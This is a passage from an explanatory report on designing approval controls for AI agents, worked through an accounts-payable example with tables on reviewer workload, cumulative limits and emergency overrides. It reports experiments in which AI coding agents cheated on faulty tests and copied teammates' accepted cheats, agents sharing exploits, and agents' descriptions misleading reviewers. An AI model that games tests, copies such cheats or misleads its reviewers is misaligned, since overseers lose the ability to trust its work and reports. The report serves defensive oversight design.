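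Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap may reflect the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent probably tempts its teammates. Vaid therefore ran another experiment that controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

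The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But when the networks moved to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

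These experiments show that cheating can spread, but they don't show a secret agreement between an agent and its approver. The agents copied from an open record, and no approver stood to gain from letting them cheat. In the one experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer ran on the same model as the workers but approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, although nearly all the recorded cheats were labeled "rejected". A reviewer can therefore stop a bad action and still leave a record of it that other agents copy.

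The log entry showing that five payments of 9,600 euros went through is the accounts department's closest equivalent to an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming, so the rates for payments could be quite different.

In a larger experiment, 100 Google DeepMind agents worked on mathematical proofs, and 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. In another case, agents shared exploits on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the board may only have encouraged cheating that had already begun, since agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

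### Testing the remedies

Companies have long used several measures against collusion among staff. They work unevenly against the three situations:

| Remedy | Manager who takes a bribe | Agents that copy a cheat | One person in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | The briber must win over someone with a different boss | Little effect if the agents share a record | Works if the company traces who controls each agent |
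| No private channel | Hinders only deals made inside the system | Little effect, because the record is open | No effect |
| Random assignment | The accomplice may not get the payment | Little effect if every approver has seen the cheat | The person's other account may not get the payment |
| Rotation | Breaks up long relationships | A new session may drop the habit | Can cause it, if someone moves from proposing to approving |
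| Later audit | Raises the risk of punishment | Helps if it corrects the record | Works if the log names people |

With separate owners, different people control the agent and its approvers, and ideally neither side can reward or dismiss the other. Using an approver from outside the company does not rule out collusion. In ACFE's fraud cases, the median loss was $240,000 when the perpetrator colluded with a vendor and $200,000 when the perpetrator colluded with another employee.

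#### Closing private channels

An agent and an AI reviewer can't make a deal without some way to communicate. Typed requests leave little room for a message, and Claude Code and Chrome already hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer can still pass information to the agent, because it gives a reason for each refusal. Restrictions on software also can't stop a thief and the manager from colluding in person.

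Cutting off all communication between agents could make matters worse. When a cheater in Vaid's experiments recommended the cheat in the team chat, cheating hardly changed. When an honest agent posted a warning there, the number of cheaters fell from 54 of 84 to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An agent that notices split payments should therefore be able to alert someone before the payments go through. People's warnings matter too, as tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as any other method.

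#### Drawing approvers at random

Suppose one of the company's five possible approvers is the thief's accomplice. If the thief can choose the approver, the fraud always succeeds. If the system draws one at random and each honest approver misses 10% of frauds, the fraud succeeds 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). Requiring two randomly drawn approvers to both approve lowers this to 4.6% if honest approvers err independently.

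The random draw that assigns an approver has to be final. If a corrupt clerk can keep withdrawing and resubmitting the payment, the accomplice's name will come up within ten draws about 89% of the time. Random assignment also needs approvers who differ. Drawing one of five copies of the same AI model, with the same instructions and records, is little better than always using the same copy.

#### Rotating people and sessions

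Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, because each can return favours later. This may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. In ACFE's survey, the perpetrator had an unusually close association with a vendor or customer in 17% of all cases and 29% of corruption cases, which fits Tirole's argument, though it can't prove it. But a manager who has just been moved to a new group of suppliers knows less about what their normal invoices look like.

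The equivalent of rotation for an AI agent is a new session without the old conversation. Vaid gave agents two problems in the same conversation. They cheated on the second 70% of the time if the first problem's record had shown them a cheat that was accepted, and 32% of the time if that record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for each batch of invoices is easy, but it helps only if the new agent doesn't read the same log.

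#### Auditing afterwards

An audit raises the chance of exposure, p, in the bribery condition, and it works best when nobody can predict which payments the auditor will examine. The auditor should have no part in the payment and should check it against the real supplier's records. ACFE associates surprise audits with lower losses and faster detection, but companies that hold them may be better run in other ways. An audit may not bring the money back, since 56% of the organisations in the survey recovered nothing.

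Audits can also correct the example that other agents see. In one of Vaid's experiments, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat never gets the label. The accounts department could likewise wait to mark payments as "accepted" in its log until someone has compared them with the original invoices. It could also remove the split payments from the log that agents read, although Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting a cheat stops others from copying it.

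## Choosing which actions need more than one approver

Separate owners, random draws and audits all take staff time, and an agent may carry out thousands of actions a day, so a company must decide which actions the agent can take alone and which need a second approver or a human.

### Four levels of control

A company can assign every action to one of four levels. In the accounts department, they might look like this:

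| Level | Consent needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | Read an invoice, match it to a purchase order, draft a payment |
| Checked | Policy service | Pay up to 10,000 euros to an account that has been in the register for at least thirty days |
| Human | Policy service and manager | Pay more than 10,000 euros, or pay a newer account |
| Forbidden | No consent is enough | Edit the supplier register, change the payment rules, pay an account that isn't in the register |

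The executor refuses a forbidden action even if the manager approves it. A person still has to edit the register, without the agent's involvement. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this separation is mandatory when a harm is irreversible and larger than the organisation can accept, because detecting it afterwards doesn't help.

To choose a level of approval, the company can first ask whether it could undo the action. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, distinguishes between restoring the data and reversing the consequences. After a mistaken transfer to a thief, the company can correct its ledger in a minute, but the thief may already have withdrawn the money.

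A delay can make some actions easier to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle level at which the agent notifies the user and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Holding payments until four o'clock gives the accounts department longer, but it protects the company only if somebody checks the pending payments.

How much harm an action could do depends on how severe each instance is and how many instances there are. *AURA-Eval* scores severity and scale separately, so leaking a password to a thousand people scores the same on severity as leaking it to one, but higher on scale. A false entry in the supplier register is dangerous because of its scale, since it can redirect every later payment to that supplier.

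Actions that reach beyond the company's own systems usually belong at a higher level. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small AI models should hand over a step, sorts agents' tool calls into four risk tiers. Searching a calendar is in the lowest tier, saving a draft email is in the next, and sending it to an outsider is in a higher one. The tier depends on the details of the call as well as the tool, since the same delete command can remove one file or thousands. Similarly, the company should set a separate level for each kind of payment.

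Some schemes rate whole agents instead of individual actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores an agent on twelve properties, including its autonomy and whether people can reverse its actions. The score can help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but it's too coarse for deciding which actions need more than one approver, because one agent both reads invoices and proposes payments.

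The company also has to ask whether an approver could tell a good request from a bad one. The accounts manager can phone a supplier to check whether it has changed banks, but probably can't judge a 2,000-line script that alters the accounting software. The company could then find an approver who can read the script, split the change into parts that somebody can check, or forbid the change.

People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company should therefore write its levels down as rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first, then those that allow them, and sending everything else to a human. In this order, a careless permission can't override a prohibition,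 and unforeseen actions go to a person. But rules that are too coarse block safe actions, and very fine rules are hard to maintain.

### A day with 400 payments

Suppose the agent proposes 400 payments in one day, and the manager has three hours to review them. Four would go to accounts that aren't in the register, so the executor refuses them. The other 396 pass the policy service's rules, with these illustrative risks:

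| Level | Payments | Average amount | Share fraudulent | Expected loss without a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 360 | 2,000 euros | 1 in 10,000 | 72 euros |
| Human | 36 | 30,000 euros | 1 in 200 | 5,400 euros |

The manager could review all 396 payments, only the 36 at the human level, or ten of those 36 chosen at random. The next table assumes that the manager catches more frauds when spending more time on each payment, and refuses 5% of genuine payments under all three options.

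| | Ten payments | 36 payments | All 396 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each payment | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Share of reviewed frauds caught | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Expected loss avoided | 1,425 euros | 4,320 euros | 1,094 euros |
| Genuine payments wrongly refused | 0 or 1 | About 2 | About 20 |
| Total delay across all payments | About 17 hours | About 56 hours | About 600 hours |

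Sending every payment to the manager avoids only a quarter of the loss that the 36 reviews avoid, because the manager has less time for each of the payments most likely to be fraudulent. If all the payments arrive before the manager starts, a reviewed payment waits about an hour and a half on average in both cases, but eleven times as many payments wait when the manager reviews everything.

The catch rates are assumptions, but the comparison doesn't depend heavily on the 20% figure. Reviewing everything would avoid more loss only if the manager caught more than 79% of frauds with 27 seconds per review, which is almost the rate assumed for five-minute reviews. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that appeared among routine ones.

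*Oversight Has a Capacity* shows the same pattern for AI agents. Each request uses up some of the human reviewer's attention, so as the system refers more actions for review, safety rises at first and then falls, with the best referral rate below 100%.

A larger staff could spend five minutes on every payment. For the 360 smaller payments, this would take 30 extra hours of work a day and avoid an expected loss of about 58 euros.

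A company can compare uses of the manager's time by estimating the loss avoided per minute:

p × L × c / t

Here p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, L is the amount at risk, c is the share of frauds that the manager would catch, and t is the review time in minutes. A five-minute review at the human level avoids an expected loss of 0.005 × 30,000 × 0.8 / 5, or 24 euros per minute of review. The same review of a smaller payment avoids about 3 cents per minute. Reviewing a large payment that the manager can't judge also avoids little loss per minute, because c is close to zero.

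*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how much each reviewer handles in a given period and tracking how long requests wait. In this example the limit is 36 payments a day. If the agent sends the manager 60 payments in one day, the 24 over the limit should wait or go to a deputy. If the system let them through without review, a hijacked agent could fill the queue with doubtful payments and then send a false one that nobody would check.

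The framework also suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. For example, the manager could review a few smaller payments at random. A thief who knew the 10,000-euro limit would then be less sure that a 9,600-euro payment would escape review.

### Large payments in small pieces

A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from sending the 48,000 euros as five payments of 9,600, because each stays at the checked level. An honest agent might do this to avoid a delay.

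A cumulative limit also counts earlier payments. Suppose the manager must approve any payment that brings the total sent to one account in the past thirty days above 10,000 euros. The first payment of 9,600 euros goes through without approval. The second would bring the total to 19,200, so it goes to the manager. The limit reduces the possible loss from 48,000 euros to 9,600 but doesn't eliminate it. The manager also needs to see the earlier payment, because the second looks ordinary by itself.

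If the total resets on the first of each month, a thief can take 9,600 euros on 31 March and another 9,600 the next day. The company can prevent this by adding up the payments over the thirty days leading up to each new payment. A thief could still take 9,600 euros every 31 days, or 115,200 euros in a year, so the company also needs a yearly limit.

A thief with five accounts can stay below the limit on each. A limit on the department's total payments wouldn't catch this, because the smaller payments alone normally come to 720,000 euros a day and the theft would add only 48,000, less than 7% of that. The total for suppliers first paid within the past year would be much smaller, so the same theft would stand out.

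The executor should keep these totals across all agents and include pending payments. Otherwise five agents could each send 9,600 euros, or one agent could submit all five payments before the first one counted. Data exports need totals too, since an agent can export a customer list fifty names at a time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* lists harm through accumulation as one of its twelve properties and gives its highest rating to accumulation across sessions.

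Cumulative limits also affect honest suppliers. If a supplier bills 4,000 euros a week, its total would exceed 10,000 euros in the third week, and every payment from then on would need the manager's approval. The manager could instead approve the supplier's annual contract once, and the policy service could deduct each payment from the contract's total. Any payment beyond that total, or to a different account, would still need the manager's approval.

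### Emergency overrides

Suppose a food warehouse's cooling contractor will stop work at six o'clock unless it receives 48,000 euros, and the manager who must approve the payment is on a plane. A deputy with the manager's ordinary powers can handle most cases like this. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends passing an unanswered request to other reviewers or to management. If no one approves the request in time, the system should normally fail closed, meaning it blocks the action.

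An emergency override lets a payment proceed without an approval that the rules require, so the company could reserve it for two named executives who must act together. Neither executive should have requested the payment or be able to edit the agent's instructions, and the agent should have no access to the override.

The override should cover one exact payment and expire within an hour. If it switched off the manager's check for the rest of the day, every other payment the agent proposed in that time would skip the check too. The policy service and executor should keep checking everything else, so that they still block forbidden actions.

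Fraudsters also often create urgency, and a thief who sends a false bank notice may well add a deadline. The company should therefore exclude recently changed accounts from the override, even though this will sometimes delay payment to an honest supplier.

Someone outside the accounts department should review each use on the next working day. The reviewer should call the supplier and check whether there was a real emergency, and should have the authority to change the procedure.

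An override can easily become the usual way to get payments approved. If normal approval takes an hour and the override takes five minutes, busy staff will learn to describe more payments as urgent. Nearly all of those payments will be genuine, so nothing bad will happen for a long time and the override will start to look safe.

The company can detect the change by counting overrides. At 36 payments a day, the manager reviews about 750 a month. Two overrides a month could be real emergencies, but 150 would mean the company was skipping the manager for one in five payments. Reprimanding staff won't help much if the normal queue is too slow, so the company may need another deputy or different levels.

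Stopping an agent needs fewer restrictions than forcing a payment through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving people the authority to stop an agent, pause its work or withdraw its tools. Anyone in the accounts department could be allowed to pause payments, because a mistaken pause usually only causes a delay.

### NIST and AWS

AC-5 is the control for separation of duties in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. It requires an organisation to document which duties it must separate and to set people's access accordingly. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it for systems with moderate or high security needs.

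AC-5 lets the organisation decide which duties to separate, so it doesn't determine whether a 48,000-euro payment needs a manager's approval. It does specify that the people who run access controls shouldn't also run the audits. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* explains that a conflict can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all its systems together. Doing so would reveal, for example, that the head of IT controls both the supplier register and the approvers' logins.

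NIST's work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for public comments on questions such as how to tie a human's approval to an agent's identity, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can predict everything it will need. The paper set no levels of approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a project to demonstrate working designs.

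In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that asking people for too many approvals creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares this with an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. It recommends narrow permissions and mentions "flight plans", which let a user approve a set of actions in advance.

NIST also intends to adapt SP 800-53 to AI agents, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the guidance for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. The title follows an executive order that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

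As a baseline, AWS recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should set the level of approval, because planted text could cause an AI model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. The rules can also depend on the time of day, how often the agent makes such requests and any recent anomalies.

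If the accounts department followed this baseline literally, all 396 payments would need human approval, although AWS warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. The guidance partly addresses this by allowing standing approvals like those in ASU. Each must cover a specific command, resource or pattern of details. Higher-risk actions either can't have a standing approval or need it reconfirmed regularly. The manager could therefore give standing approval for routine payments to each established supplier and renew it every three months.

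AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. The reasoning may help them understand an unusual request, but it could also mislead them, as the agents' descriptions did in tests by Kodathala and colleagues.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act goes further than this guidance in one narrow area: remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in camera footage. According to paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

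The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate, so the police are not automatically exempt. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

According to an explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. An organisation might therefore need only one person besides the operator. The word "separately" should rule out primed checks like those in the children's hospital.

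The two-person rule doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. The EU originally set the date for 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But the amending law, available on EUR-Lex, requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

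Article 14(5) doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices. For high-risk systems in general, Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the system's risk, its autonomy and how people use it. Assigning actions to levels follows the same idea, but Article 14 lets the companies that supply and use the systems set the levels.

### Where to remove approvals and where to keep them

Requiring fewer approvals is practical because people can leave agents to work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and received three proposed code changes.

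Anthropic published this article to promote auto mode, but even the satisfied customers it describes still restrict some actions. Nuro's engineers forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Together with the actions that auto mode allows without review, these choices closely resemble the four levels.

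Human approval can be worth requiring for high-stakes changes even if people are no better than software at spotting danger. A manager can call the supplier, knows about a dispute that nobody recorded, and has the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf. Such changes are also rare enough that each can get several minutes of attention. But if the manager has no extra information and approves whatever the policy service recommends, the approval mostly adds delay and gives the company someone to blame if the change goes wrong.

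Planting frauds can help a company find out which of these describes its own managers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends comparing what people catch under a normal workload with what a careful, unhurried review finds. If the manager catches a planted fraud in an unhurried review but misses it at the usual pace, the queue is too long. If the manager misses it both times, more time won't help, and the company needs better evidence on the screen, a different approver or a rule that forbids the payment.
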